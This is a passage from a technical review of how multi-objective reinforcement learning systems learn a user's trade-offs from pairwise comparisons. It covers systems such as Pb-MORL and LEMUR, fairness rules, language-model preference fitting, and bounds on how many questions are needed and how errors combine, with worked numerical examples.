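where μ(π) is the policy's predicted utility, σ(π) is the variance of that prediction, n is the number of questions so far, and n_π is the number that included π. The constant α sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose α is 0.2 and the user has answered ten questions. A policy with a predicted utility of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1 that has appeared four times scores 0.70. One with a predicted utility of 0.4 and a variance of 0.3 that has appeared once scores 0.75, so it comes first although it looks worse. The user compares the two policies with the highest scores, and can also call them equally good. The system adds the answer to a Gaussian process model of the user's utility.

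Next, the system uses this model to decide what to train. Suppose the policies the user seems to like best have weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on the first objective. The system lays out an even grid of weights, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and moves each one part of the way towards the nearer of the two. Moving them halfway gives 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The system draws some of these new weights at random, pairs each with a promising policy, and continues training that policy under its new weight. It also continues training the promising policies under their old weights. Without the new weights, the search tended to get stuck on the best policies found early.

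This concentrates the whole set of policies on what the user wants. On a simulated walking robot whose user cared only about saving energy, the best policy was as close to the user's target as the best from an algorithm that learned the entire front, both at a distance of 7.500. But the set's average distance was 7.51, compared with 7.79 for the other algorithm, so the user would have fewer irrelevant policies to look through.

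Li and Guo also tried fewer questions. Ten were enough on some tasks but clearly harmed the results on others, and 40 were not significantly better than 20. They then replaced the Gaussian process with two other models of the user, a support vector machine that learns a ranking and a model that learns a weight vector. The table shows the distance from the best policy to the user's target when the user cared only about the first objective.

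| Task | Gaussian process | Ranking machine | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 2.36 | 6.32 | 9.24 |
| Hopping robot, two objectives | 6.22 | 9.57 | 9.42 |
| Four-legged "ant" robot | 7.71 | 8.33 | 7.75 |
| Small power grids | 1.149 | 1.149 | 1.149 |

Li and Guo conclude that learning weights is less reliable than learning how much the user likes different outcomes. But a weight vector can perfectly represent the preferences of a user who cares about only one objective, so the failures on the first two tasks must come from how the system estimated or used the weights, not from assuming linear utility. The Gaussian process could also represent a user with curved utility, but the system still trains its policies on weighted sums. It might predict that such a user would like D, worth (4, 7), without ever training a policy to reach it.

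*Promptable Behaviors*, the earlier robotics system, trains a single policy for all weights and infers a user's weights from requests, demonstrations or comparisons. For example, a user might say that a child is asleep and that the robot should fetch an apple quietly. Comparisons worked better than requests or demonstrations in an evaluation that included people.

Both systems need someone to write the reward functions. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026), a language model writes them. The system trains a policy with equal weights on the resulting rewards, fits the weights to people's preferences, and then moves the policy along the Pareto front to match. On most tasks, it did better than rewards designed by experts. But the user's answers can only change the weights on rewards the language model has written, so if no reward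 measures noise, no choice of weights will make the robot quiet.

### Judging under a stated weighting

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to learn the reward functions rather than the weights, which are known. Their system, Pb-MORL, shows a "teacher" two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and asks which stretch is better under those weights. It models the answers with the logistic likelihood.

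The weights have to vary between questions. If every question used equal weights, the answers would depend only on the sum of the two objectives, so the network could not distinguish a reward of (8, 4) from one of (6, 6). Answers under unequal weights show the difference. The system trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, asks the teacher more questions at intervals, and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the network changes. An operator can later change the weights without retraining, for example to emphasize cost when electricity is expensive.

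Mu and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent teacher's answers contain enough information to find every policy that is best for some weighted sum. They also prove that asking about one objective at a time is enough to find the whole Pareto front, including policies like D. The second proof relies on comparing every policy with every other, so it does not give a practical training method.

In the experiments, the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. On three standard benchmarks, the system achieved about the same average utility as an algorithm given the true rewards. It achieved higher average utility than that algorithm on a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway. The program's answers contained no information missing from the true rewards, so this advantage probably arose because the learned rewards were easier to optimise, and it might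 not appear with a different training algorithm. Mu and colleagues suggest instead that preferences guide learning more flexibly in complex systems.

A person would find this teacher's job hard. Suppose one video clip is worth (8, 3) and another (5, 9). The first clip is better by 6.5 to 6.2 if the first objective has a weight of 0.7, but the second is better by 6.6 to 6.0 if that weight is 0.6. The person would have to estimate both outcomes from the videos, apply the stated weights and compare the totals, which is the kind of numerical judgment that comparisons were meant to avoid. The weights also have no clear meaning, because the system has not yet learned the scales of the objectives.

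The number of questions is another obstacle. Each round of Pb-MORL requires comparing 300 pairs under each of ten weightings, or 3,000 questions. At ten seconds per answer, one round would take a person more than eight hours.

Questions about a single objective, such as "Which robot is faster?", are much easier to answer, but they don't determine the trade-off between objectives. For example, doubling all the speed rewards would not change any correct answer about speed, but it would change which policy is best at equal weights.

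### One reward model for each teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats each teacher's overall judgment as a separate objective. This suits cases where teachers know about different things. For example, an ordinary operator can tell whether a robot has picked up an object, but it may take an expert to judge whether the grip will wear out the robot's hand.

LEMUR first has the robot explore without asking the teachers any questions. It rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states and stores what happens. It then shows each teacher pairs of 50-step segments from this exploration and trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers. Six policies learn at the same time, each with different weights on the reward models, and they share their experience. At intervals, LEMUR asks more questions, updates the reward models and recalculates the stored rewards.

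The weights on the teachers never come from anyone's answers. Someone still has to choose from the six policies at the end. A later section considers how much a user can lose by choosing from such a small set.

In the main experiments, the teachers were programs with conflicting preferences, such as one that favoured fast running and one that favoured saving energy. On the simulated running robot, LEMUR achieved more than 90% of the return that the same algorithm got when given the teachers' true utilities, even when one teacher put a weight of 0.9 on speed and the other 0.1. By default, it asked each teacher 3,900 questions on this task, though 260 were enough for adequate policies.

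The length of the segments mattered more than how the questions were chosen. With 300 questions per teacher, segments of 50 steps eventually led to better policies than segments of 35 steps or a single step. Picking the pairs that the reward models were most uncertain about gave only a modest improvement over picking at random. A longer segment shows the teacher more behaviour, so each answer may give more information about what the policy should do.

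The standard version of LEMUR also uses stated weightings. It is given each teacher's weights on the underlying rewards, and each question uses a slightly different set. If a teacher's weight on speed is 0.6, the weight used in the questions varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so one question might use 0.52 and the next 0.67. Supplying these weights assumes part of what elicitation is supposed to find out, so Adikari and colleagues also tested a version without them. It still learned good compromises, but its returns were lower and varied more between runs.

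Two of the researchers also tested the system by acting as teachers themselves, one looking for fast running and the other for calm, low-effort movement. They compared videos side by side and could call a pair equally good or skip it if they found it incomparable. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes. A policy trained only on the first person's answers ran with long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a policy that combined the two styles.

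This was a demonstration without numerical results. The teachers knew the method and had written instructions on what to prefer. The trial shows that people can give enough answers for the system to learn visibly different behaviours, but ordinary users might be slower or less consistent.

| System | What it learns | Number of answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Guo | Trade-off | 40 | Program |
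| Mu and colleagues | Objectives | 3,000 per round | Program |
| Adikari and colleagues, main tests | Objectives | 260 to 5,200 per teacher on the running task | Program |
| Adikari and colleagues, trial with people | Objectives | 200 per teacher | The researchers |

The tasks and standards of success differ, so these numbers don't measure efficiency directly. But a difference is expected, because with two known objectives, a linear utility has only one unknown weight, whereas a reward model has to learn how good each action is in every situation. A system can therefore save a user's time by learning the objectives once, from many people, and asking each new user only about the trade-off between them.

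### When people disagree

The simplest way to learn from many people is to pool all their comparisons and train one reward model. This can favour an option that is poor for people on average. Suppose 60% of users have w = 0.62 and 40% have w = 0.3.

| Policy | Utility at w = 0.62 | Utility at w = 0.3 | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.92 | 60% |
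| B (6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 50% |
| C (0, 10) | 3.8 | 7.0 | 5.08 | 40% |

The larger group prefers A to B and B to C, and the smaller group ranks them in the opposite order. If the system asks about every pair equally often, A wins the most comparisons, so the pooled reward model ranks it first. But A has the lowest average utility, because the larger group only slightly prefers it to B and the smaller group strongly dislikes it. Adikari and colleagues cite a proof that pooled training behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

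In the LEMUR experiments, an agent trained on pooled answers made almost no progress, and neither did one that learned a separate reward model for each teacher and maximised the average. The paper presents this as evidence against combining conflicting preferences into one number. However, the average of two linear utility functions is also a linear utility function, so it should be possible to train a reasonable policy for it. The results may be due more to the training setup. LEMUR had six policies that shared their experience, and its performance fell most when this sharing was removed. It was also scored on the best of its six policies for each teacher, while the other two agents had only one policy each.

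Another way to combine people's preferences is to learn how much each person should count. MORAL, an earlier system, infers a reward function for each person from demonstrations, then learns weights on these functions from comparisons. Someone still has to make those comparisons on behalf of everyone, and that person's view of a good compromise determines the result.

A system can instead follow a fairness rule. Siddique (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learns several rewards from preferences based on overall welfare, and trains a policy to maximise a welfare function. One such function, the generalized Gini welfare, gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. For two people, a common version is

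2/3 × the lower utility + 1/3 × the higher utility.

For one user from each group in the example, this gives 4.07 for A, 6 for B and 4.87 for C, so the system would choose B. The teachers in Siddique's experiments were programs, and some gave short-sighted or faulty answers. The method still produced policies that balanced efficiency and fairness.

The method did much worse in Adikari and colleagues' comparison, where it made progress on only one of four tasks. The Gini fairness rule was probably not the problem. On the robot tasks, they ran the method with a training algorithm that also made LEMUR learn far more slowly, and when LEMUR used its own algorithm, it performed about as well with the Gini rule as with weighted sums. The rule does require the designer to decide in advance how much extra weight to give the worst-off person, a moral choice that comparisons between policies cannot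 settle.

### Language models

Developers usually fit chatbots to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train one reward model on many people's comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. A multi-objective version has a separate reward model for each quality, such as thoroughness and brevity. Each possible answer has a vector of scores, so the system can estimate a user's weights the same way it would for policies.

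Suitable questions are easier to find with language models than in robotics. To test whether a user's weight on thoroughness is below 0.4, for example, the system needs two answers between which a user with w = 0.4 would be indifferent, such as answers with scores of (8, 4) and (5, 6). A language model can write dozens of answers to the same request, and the reward models can score them immediately, so the system can search them for such a pair. A robotics system can only choose pairs from the policies it has already trained.

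People judge the whole answer. A user may pick the shorter of two answers because the longer one contains a mistake, and the system would wrongly infer that this user values brevity. The system can reduce such errors by using pairs of answers that differ in only one way, or by asking the same question about several topics.

Once the system has estimated the weights, it can apply them without training a new model for each user. The simplest way is to generate several answers and show the one with the highest weighted score. With equal weights, for example, it would choose an answer scored (6, 6) over others scored (9, 2) and (2, 9). This takes extra computation for every reply and only helps if the answers differ. Adikari and colleagues mention Vector Policy Optimization, which trains a language model to produce answers spread along the Pareto front. A separate step then selects from them.

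A second way is to train one model that takes the weights as an input, as Pb-MORL does for control tasks. A third is to train one model per objective and average their internal parameters. This approach, known from a method called Rewarded Soups, needs only one calculation per user and produces a single model. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two models, the combined model has parameters

(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂,

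where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the user's weights.

Averaging the parameters of two policies differs from choosing between the policies at random, and it can fail badly. Adikari and colleagues tried averaging on the simulated running robot, with one policy trained for each of two programmed teachers.

| λ | Return for the first teacher | Return for the second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
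| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The policy halfway between the two was about a third as good for both teachers as the policies nearer to either end. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if the models' parameters stay close enough together during training. This is more likely for language models that start from the same fully trained model than for robot policies that start from random parameters. A developer should still test the averaged models, because they could perform poorly even when the user's weights are estimated correctly.

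All three ways depend on the reward models covering what the user cares about. If a user likes humour and no reward model measures it, the system may attribute their choices to thoroughness or brevity instead. Variational preference learning, another method that Adikari and colleagues discuss, doesn't use fixed objectives. It uses many people's conflicting comparisons to learn how users tend to differ, summarises each user as a short list of numbers, and estimates this list for a new user from a few answers. The list could capture a taste for humour if enough earlier users shared it. However, the numbers aren't labelled, so a user can't check or correct them directly, as they could with a weight on brevity.

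Developers also have to decide how to divide a limited number of labels among the objectives. As a rough model, suppose that the error variance of each reward model is sᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is its number of labels and sᵢ measures how noisy they are. If the errors are independent, the variance of a user's estimated utility is

Σᵢ wᵢ² sᵢ² / nᵢ.

For a fixed total, this is smallest when each nᵢ is proportional to wᵢsᵢ. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and equally noisy labels, the best split puts 800 of 1,000 labels on the first objective. An even split would need 1,360 labels to reach the same precision. So when a model serves one user or a group with similar priorities, there is reason to ask about the trade-off before collecting all the labels. If the users' weights vary widely, a more even split is safer.

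## How many questions are needed to find the preferred policy?

If every question has two possible answers, q questions can produce at most 2^q sequences of answers. A system that always finds the right policy needs at least one sequence for each of the N policies that might be best, so in the worst case it must ask at least log₂ N questions. The minimum is two questions for A, B and C, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6, and six for 64 policies. Allowing a third answer, such as "equally good", lowers the minimum to log₃ N, or four questions for 64 policies.

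The halving search for two objectives and linear utility needs the fewest yes-or-no questions possible. With three or more objectives, there may be no question that splits the policies evenly.

### Counting with more objectives

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies the harder task of ranking n options completely. They assume the user has an ideal point in d-dimensional space and prefers options closer to it, a model that also covers linear utility. Without this structure, 100 options can be in 100! different orders, so finding the right one takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers. In two dimensions, only about 12 million of these orders are possible, and the minimum drops to 24. In general, the number of possible orders grows like n^(2d), so the minimum grows like 2d log₂ n.

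Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm goes through the options one by one and skips every comparison whose result already follows from earlier answers. To rank n options in d dimensions, it needs on average at most a constant multiple of d log n questions. Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient. With 100 options in two dimensions, there are 4,950 pairs, and asking about 3,500 of them at random gives at most a 50% chance of determining the order.

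The worst case also takes many more questions than the average case. Even in two dimensions, one order can border on n − 1 others, and the system needs an answer at every border to confirm it. Shao and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for linear utility, where the number of comparisons can grow in proportion to the number of options. They avoid it by letting the system ask about mixtures of policies that are not candidates themselves.

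### Finding the policy or finding the weights

In the running example, "A or B?" and "B or C?" are enough to show that B is the user's best policy, but w could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Finding w to within 0.01 would take six questions, each halving the range of possible weights. Every further decimal place would take three or four more, without changing the choice of B.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove how many error-free answers are enough to find the weights. For k objectives and an error of at most ε, the number is

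O(k log(√k/ε)),

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The weights add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are free. The system searches along each of these k − 1 dimensions by repeated halving until it has confined the weights to a small box.

This works only because the system chooses its questions. Ge and colleagues also consider a system that has to learn from whatever pairs it receives. If the answers contain no errors, the system can learn to predict the user's choices between similar pairs, and the number of answers it needs grows roughly like k/ε, where ε is now the share of wrong predictions. But it may never find the weights w. If one option in every pair is better on all objectives, such as (8, 6) against (5, 5), the system can predict every answer perfectly but learns nothing about w.

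Random errors can help here. Under the logistic model with λ = 1, a user with w = 0.55 would choose (8, 6) over (5, 5) 89% of the time, and one with w = 0.3 would do so 83% of the time. With enough repetitions, the system could infer the weight from how often the user makes a mistake. However, this requires the right model of the user's errors, including the value of λ.

Measuring the weight more precisely can be worth the extra questions if the set of policies may change. Suppose training later produces a policy worth (8, 4), which beats B when w is above 0.5 and A when w is below 2/3. A system that has only narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.6 has to ask the user another question, while one that has measured w as 0.55 can switch to the new policy immediately.

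### Shao and colleagues' algorithm

A Markov decision process with just ten states and five actions has almost 10 million policies that assign one action to each state. Shao and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of questions depends on the number of objectives, not the number of policies. It estimates how much weight the user gives each objective, then computes the best policy for those weights.

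The system has a complete model of the environment, and the user's utility is linear. When two policies differ in utility by more than an indifference threshold ε, the user always picks the better one. Otherwise the user calls them indistinguishable. The system is not given ε. There is also a "do nothing" policy worth zero on every objective, such as staying at home instead of travelling.

The system first finds a benchmark policy that the user values highly. It computes the best policy for each objective separately, here A and C, and asks the user to compare them. For the user with w = 0.55, A is worth 5.5 and C is worth 4.5, so A becomes the benchmark. With k objectives, the user's favourite of these k policies is worth at least about 1/k of the best possible utility, because no policy can do better on an objective than the policy computed for it. In the example, no policy can be worth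 more than 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, so A is worth at least half as much as the user's best policy.

The system then adds policies until their value vectors span all the directions in which policies can differ. Each time, it looks for a direction at right angles to the value vectors it already has and chooses the policy that reaches furthest along it. A's value vector is (10, 0), so the remaining direction is the second objective. C reaches furthest along that direction, so A and C become the basis policies. This step requires computation but no questions.

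Next, the system measures how much each basis policy is worth relative to the benchmark. A comparison shows only which of the two is better, so the system dilutes the benchmark by mixing it with doing nothing. Following A with probability 0.5 and otherwise doing nothing is worth half as much as A. The system adjusts the probability by halving the remaining range until the user can't tell the mixture from C. With ε = 0.05, the whole conversation is as follows:

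| Question | Utilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 5.5 and 4.5 | A |
| C, or A with probability 0.5? | 4.5 and 2.75 | C |
| C, or A with probability 0.75? | 4.5 and 4.13 | C |
| C, or A with probability 0.875? | 4.5 and 4.81 | The mixture |
| C, or A with probability 0.8125? | 4.5 and 4.47 | Indistinguishable |

The last answer means that C is worth about 0.8125 times as much as A, so

0.8125 × 10w = 10(1 − w),

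which gives w ≈ 0.552. The best policy for this weight is B, although the user has never seen B. The algorithm as published also allows for a basis policy that is worth more than the benchmark. It therefore starts its search at a ratio of 2k, which is 4 here, and would ask three more questions.

Two direct comparisons would have been enough in this small example. The algorithm becomes useful when there are too many policies to list. With k objectives, it needs k − 1 questions to choose the benchmark and then runs at most k − 1 searches. A system can also reuse much of the computation across users. The later basis policies depend only on the benchmark, and there are at most k possible benchmarks, so a system with thousands of users computes at most k sets of these policies.

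### How good is the resulting policy?

Shao and colleagues prove that the algorithm asks O(k log(k/ε)) questions and that the user loses at most

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) ε^(1/3))

in utility, where d is the number of dimensions that the policies' value vectors span. The proof in their appendix ends with an exponent of d + 16/3 instead, which makes the bound somewhat looser but doesn't change how it depends on d or ε.

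In a variant of the algorithm, the system ignores directions in which the policies hardly differ. With the right cut-off, the loss is at most

O(k^(13/6) ε^(1/3)).

The second bound is a much better guarantee when there are many objectives. If the value vectors span every dimension, going from two objectives to six multiplies the first bound by about 1,500 and the second by about 11. To set the cut-off, the system needs an estimate of ε, which it can get by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself. The user in the example can only just tell A from a mixture that follows A 99% of the time, because the difference in utility is 0.055.

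The threshold is a property of the user, so asking more questions can't lower it. A user with a threshold 1,000 times lower would answer about ten more questions in each search, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and the bound on that user's loss would be ten times lower.

The cube root comes from the choice of cut-off. Call the cut-off δ. If the system ignores every direction in which no policy reaches further than δ, the user can lose an amount proportional to δ. If it keeps a direction in which the policies barely differ, a small error in a measured ratio can cause a large error in the weights. In the proof, the resulting loss is proportional to ε/δ². Leaving out constants, the total is

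δ + ε/δ².

For ε = 0.001, a cut-off of 0.01 gives a total of about 10, a cut-off of 0.1 gives 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives about 0.5. The best cut-off and the total it gives are both proportional to ε^(1/3).

Shao and colleagues don't know whether this dependence on ε can be improved, but they give an example in which it looks too pessimistic. The basis policies have values (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, η, −η), where η is small. For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the estimates of the second and third weights can each be off by about 0.05, which is 50 times the threshold. The two errors nearly cancel for every policy that could exist in this example, so no policy's estimated utility is off by more than 0.0025. Proofs of such bounds usually limit the error in the weights first, which can greatly overstate the loss when the policies don't differ in the direction of the error. If the errors always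 cancel like this, the loss might be proportional to ε itself.

### Mistakes and lotteries

The guarantee depends on the user never misjudging a difference larger than ε. Suppose the user prefers the mixture by mistake in the second question. The system then searches only below 0.5, where C is always better by at least 1.75, so the user never says "indistinguishable", and the published search has no other way to stop. If the system stopped after a fixed number of questions, it would settle on a ratio of about 0.5, estimate w as 0.67 and choose A, at a loss of 0.5. A long run of identical answers would be a warning sign, and the system could then repeat an earlier question.

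The user must also value a lottery at its average. Most of the questions are of the form "C for certain, or A with some probability and otherwise nothing?" Many people would accept a lower average outcome to avoid the risk of getting nothing. A user with w = 0.62 should be indifferent when the probability of A is 0.61. If caution raises this probability to 0.70, the system estimates w as 0.59 and chooses B instead of A, so the user loses 0.2. Describing each mixture by its average outcome, or as a weighted trajectory set, would make the question easier to understand, but a trajectory set would also make the risk more visible.

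The system needs a policy that the user values at zero, or at least one whose utility it already knows relative to the other policies. For this policy, Shao and colleagues suggest diluting coffee with water when the options are coffee beans, and leaving a question unanswered when they are chatbot replies. But some problems have no suitable way of doing nothing. A reservoir operator who does nothing may cause a flood, and an ambulance service can't treat doing nothing as neutral.

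### When answers contain random errors

If the user sometimes answers wrongly at random, a system can ask the same question several times and go with the majority. Let g be the gap between the probability of a correct answer and 1/2. The number of repetitions needed is proportional to 1/g². With logistic errors and λ = 1, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Difference in utility | Correct answers | Repetitions |
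|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (B and C) | 82% | 5 |
| 0.5 (B and A) | 62% | 43 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | About 1,080 |

Ge and colleagues extend their search for the weights by replacing each question with a batch of repeated ones. If the user's answers to a question are almost evenly split, the search treats the weights as close to the boundary being tested and moves on to the next dimension. Otherwise, it follows the majority answer. The batch size grows roughly as 1/ε² because the last questions in each search offer the user nearly equal options.

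If a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the system can skip the 1,080 repetitions, much as a minimax system stops once the maximum regret is low enough.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the user misunderstands it and gives the same wrong answer each time. To handle such persistent errors, Jamieson and Nowak have the system ask the user to compare an option with several others instead of repeating one comparison. It can then find an approximately correct ranking with O(d log² n) questions.

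Several recent papers show that the cost of random errors is unavoidable. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) considers N options in which every pair has the same gap g. Any method that finds the best option with an error probability of at most δ needs a number of comparisons proportional to

N log(1/δ)/g²,

even if it knows g in advance. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that ranking options correctly takes a number of answers proportional to V/ε², where V is the variance of the user's errors and ε is the smallest difference in utility that matters. This holds even when every answer is a complete ranking. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) derives a lower bound that depends on the particular utilities, so a problem with a clear winner requires fewer comparisons than one with many near-ties.

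These papers treat the options as unrelated, so an answer about A and B gives no information about C. When the system knows every policy's value vector and utility is linear, each answer gives information about all the policies, and the number of objectives can replace N. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) states an upper bound of O(k log(1/δ)/ε²) comparisons and a lower bound proportional to k/ε² for learning with several objectives, but it only sketches the proofs. The lower-bound sketch distinguishes between just two possible sets of preferences, and such an argument ordinarily yields 1/ε² without the factor k.

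### Regret bounds for comparisons

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous result. Its system asks the user to compare two options in each of T rounds, and the answers follow the logistic model. A round's regret is the average, over its two options, of how much the best option's chance of beating that option exceeds 1/2. With λ = 1, the best option, B, beats A 62% of the time and C 82% of the time, so asking "A or C?" adds about 0.22 to the total regret. Asking "A or B?" adds only 0.06, because B has no regret.

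Kayal and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret after T questions is at most

O(√(Γ(T) T)).

Here Γ(T) is the maximum information gain, the most that T comparisons could reveal about the utility function. It depends on how complicated the function might be. For linear utility over d features, Γ(T) grows like d log T. For the smooth functions described by the kernel in GUTS, it grows like a power of log T. For rougher functions, it grows like a power of T because they have more local detail to learn.

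With linear utility and two features, and ignoring constants, the formula gives a total regret of about 30 after 100 questions and 430 after 10,000. The average regret per question therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.04.

The system asks questions in rounds of increasing length. With 10,000 questions in total, the first round has 100 and the second 1,000. Within a round, the system repeatedly asks about the pair whose result it is least sure of. At the end of each round, it drops every option that is very unlikely to be the best. This leaves closer comparisons, which improves the bound. When one option is much better, the user almost always picks it, so the answer hardly shows how much better it is. An earlier bound includes the square of a constant that represents this problem, and the constant exceeds 22,000 if utilities range from −5 to 5. The new bound doesn't depend on that constant once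 the total number of questions is large enough.

For linear utility, the result also implies that about

d log(1/δ)/ε²

questions are enough to find a nearly best option, one that the true best would beat with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. This is the same order as when the user gives a noisy numerical score for each option. Kayal and colleagues argue that their bounds are close to the best possible because they match known lower bounds for scores. They present this as an informal argument, since those lower bounds assume a different distribution of errors.

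A system can apply the theorem to several objectives by using the value vectors as the features. With linear utility, d is then the number of objectives, k. For six objectives and ε = 0.01, the theorem's k/ε² is 60,000, whereas Shao and colleagues' k log₂(k/ε) is about 55. The two formulas leave out constants and define ε differently. But most of the difference arises because the theorem assumes a user who makes random errors even on important questions, while Shao and colleagues assume one who is perfectly reliable above a threshold.

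Using the theorem this way requires the system to already know the value vectors. The bound doesn't include the pulls or training runs needed to estimate them. It also counts regret for every option shown to the user, which makes sense if the user has to eat at both restaurants but not if they only read two descriptions. In the second case, the number of questions needed to make a good final choice matters more.

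### When the environment is unknown

A system that doesn't know the environment has to collect two kinds of data, samples from the environment and answers from the user. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, proves how many samples are needed before the system can serve any user with linear utility. The system knows the reward for every state and action on each of k objectives but not the probabilities of moving between states. It can ask a simulator for a random next state after any action in any state. With S states and A actions, it needs about

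(S A H³/ε²) × min{S, log(ek)}

samples to find a policy within ε of the best for every possible weight vector. Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and e is about 2.718. Wang also proves a matching lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors in quantities other than k.

The part before the multiplication sign is the number of samples needed for a single user whose weights the system knows from the start. Collecting enough samples for every possible user multiplies this number by only about 1.7 for two objectives and 5.6 for 100, and never by more than the number of states. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to the number of objectives. So in the worst case, asking about the user's preferences before collecting data saves surprisingly few samples.

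Reymond and colleagues found that asking only at the end gives the worst results, but for a different problem. In their bandits, the rewards are unknown and early answers show which arms to pull more often, whereas in Wang's problem, data about how the environment behaves is useful for every weight vector. The theorem also excludes the computation needed to find a policy for each user, which is often the main reason to ask early.

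Two other results on learning with "preferences" also count samples, so they don't bound how many questions a system must ask a user whose preferences it doesn't know. *FraPPE* (Das, Shukla and Basu, 2025) assumes the user's preferences are given as a rule about which reward vectors are better than others. It proves a lower bound on the number of arm pulls needed to identify every Pareto-optimal arm under this rule, and its algorithm reaches that bound in the limit as the allowed probability of error goes to zero. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds that match in the same limit for another identification problem with several objectives.

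The regret bounds of Cao and colleagues cover unknown arms and unknown weights, but they rely on overall ratings. None of these results gives the smallest combination of samples and pairwise questions for a system that has to learn both the environment and the user's weights. Shao and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment first and then running their algorithm on the model. With enough samples for Wang's guarantee, the system would have a good policy ready for any weights the user's answers might imply. Errors in the model or in the estimated weights could still lead it to choose a policy that is worse for the user than the best one.

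## How do errors in the policies and in the estimated utility combine?

A system can choose badly because training did not find the best policy for the user, because its estimates of the policies' values are wrong, or because it has misjudged what the user wants. A short, standard argument gives an upper bound on the combined loss from these errors. The actual loss is often much smaller than this bound and depends on which policies the system has learned.

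### A bound on the total loss

Let Z be the value vector of the user's best policy, Y that of the best policy for this user in the learned set, and X that of the policy the system selects. A hat marks an estimate, so X̂ is the system's estimate of X. The argument assumes that:

- Y is worth at most ε less to the user than Z (the front error).
- Every estimated value vector is within δ of the true one.
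- The estimated utility û is within η of the true utility u at every estimated value vector (the utility error).
- The true utility changes by at most L when a value vector moves by 1.

The system selects the policy with the highest estimated utility. The bound then takes six steps:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| u(X) ≥ u(X̂) − Lδ | X̂ is within δ of X |
| u(X̂) ≥ û(X̂) − η | û is within η of u |
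| û(X̂) ≥ û(Ŷ) | The system preferred X̂ to Ŷ |
| û(Ŷ) ≥ u(Ŷ) − η | û is within η of u |
| u(Ŷ) ≥ u(Y) − Lδ | Ŷ is within δ of Y |
| u(Y) ≥ u(Z) − ε | The front error is at most ε |

Putting these together gives

u(Z) − u(X) ≤ ε + 2η + 2Lδ.

The errors in utility and value count twice because the system may both overrate the policy it selects and underrate a better one. With linear utility and weights that add up to 1, L is 1 if δ is the largest error on any single objective. For example, if ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.5 of utility.

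Training errors and measurement errors enter the bound separately. If training stops early and leaves B at (5.5, 5.5) instead of (6, 6), the front error for the user with w = 0.55 is 0.5, even if the system measures B perfectly. Measuring B again could reduce δ but would not change ε.

### When a policy is missing

Suppose the system knows the exact values of A (10, 0), B (6, 6) and C (0, 10), so δ is 0. The utility error is then ten times the error in the weight. The table shows the actual loss and the bound for the user with w = 0.55, first with all three policies and then with B missing.

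| Estimated w | Loss with A, B and C | Bound | Loss with only A and C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When all three policies are available, an error in the weight causes no utility loss as long as the estimate stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If training has missed B, the user loses 0.5 even with a perfect estimate, because A is the best policy left. An estimate of 0.45, which was harmless when B was available, now leads to the choice of C and a loss of 1.5.

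Testing each part of the system separately would not reveal this. Using the estimate of 0.45 with a complete set would produce no loss, and using the correct weight with the incomplete set would produce a loss of 0.5, but the two errors together cause a loss three times as large.

Having B available limits the user's loss because B is a compromise between A and C. When w moves by 0.01, the difference in utility between A and B changes by 0.1, while the difference between A and C changes by 0.2. The loss from a wrong choice between A and C therefore grows twice as fast with the error in w. When B is missing, overestimating w adds nothing to the loss, so the direction of the error also matters.

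The bound can't be tightened in general. With only A and C, an estimate just below 0.5 has a utility error of about 0.5. The bound is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which equals the user's loss. In most other rows the bound is far larger than the loss, because it doesn't account for how a small error usually leaves the choice unchanged.

### How far value estimates can move

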